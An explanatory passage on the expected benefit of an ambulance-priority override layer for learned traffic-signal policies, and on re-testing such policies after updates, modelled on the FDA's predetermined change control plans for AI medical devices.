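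Suppose an ambulance is present at 1 in 10,000 decisions, and the city counts each second of its time as 50 seconds of a car's. Switching the light saves the ambulance 20 seconds and costs other traffic 120 vehicle-seconds, so b = 20 × 50 − 120 = 880. A false alarm costs the same 120. If the gate detects 90% of ambulances and raises false alarms at 0.05% of ordinary decisions, then

$$B=0.0001\times0.9\times880-0.9999\times0.0005\times120\approx0.019.$$

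The layer gains about 0.019 vehicle-seconds per decision, or about 330 a day. If the false-alarm rate doubles to 0.1%, the gain becomes a loss of about 700 a day. The layer would also cause a net loss if ambulances came half as often as the city assumed. These inputs therefore need their own error ranges.

A layer that slows every decision, as VLMLight's image descriptions do, has an extra cost to subtract even when its gate never triggers.

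When a policy has a new reward or more training, testers can directly measure how the change affects rare events and ordinary decisions. If the change improves each event by ΔE and worsens each ordinary decision by ΔO, its net benefit per decision is p ΔE − (1 − p) ΔO, where p is the fraction of decisions that involve an event. With the same ambulances, a perfect response saves an average of 0.088 vehicle-seconds per decision. Adding 0.1 vehicle-seconds of delay to each ordinary decision would cancel that benefit. To detect such a small loss, testers need long ordinary runs with matched traffic.

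### What to test again after a change

Medical regulators already have rules for trained systems that change after approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. As Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the manufacturer can then make each covered change without a new application.

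FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives detailed advice on the tests. It isn't legally binding, and FDA's 2025 version has since replaced it, keeping the same three parts: the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The 2024 advice includes the following:

- Test the whole device as well as the altered model.
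- Check the functions that the change should leave alone.
- Compare the new version with both the original and the previous version.
- Keep the test data away from the developers.
- Set the pass marks in advance, and do not release a change that fails them.

Comparing each updated policy with the original prevents a slow decline. If each update were compared only with the previous version and allowed to lose one percentage point of ambulance detection, five updates could lose five points without failing a test.

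One of the FDA's hypothetical examples resembles an ambulance gate. A manufacturer's plan allows it to retrain a patient monitor to raise fewer false alarms, provided the monitor's detection rate stays within a fixed margin of the original. If the new model can also predict a patient's decline, the manufacturer needs a new application before advertising that ability, because the plan included no tests for it. By the same logic, a city that extends an ambulance layer to road closures should test the extension as a new function.

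Checking such a margin takes many events. Suppose two gates both detect 95% of ambulances, and the city wants to show that the new one is no more than two percentage points worse. If each gate is tested on separate ambulances, the city would need about 1,500 per gate for an 80% chance of showing this at 95% confidence. Replaying the same ambulances to both gates would usually take fewer.

Applied to a traffic signal, these principles lead to different amounts of work for each kind of change.

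| Change | What still holds | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New override layer | Earlier results for the policy, wherever the layer neither acts nor causes delay | The gate, the layer's actions, the return of control and recovery time |
| New language model or prompt in the layer | The same | Every event type, invalid answers and response time |
| New reward | The safety proof of an unchanged filter | All ordinary and event performance |
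| Retraining with the same reward | The safety proof of an unchanged filter | All ordinary and event performance, including events the old policy handled well |

An override layer is easier to test than new weights, which can change a policy's behaviour in any run. With matched traffic, any run in which the layer does nothing should reproduce the old run exactly. In the two-armed robot test, the gate called the specialist in 124 of 1,000 episodes, so engineers could concentrate on those.

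After a reward redesign, testers can't compare the old and new returns, because the two rewards measure different things. Testers need to judge both policies by the same measure, such as seconds of waiting.

Only 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).
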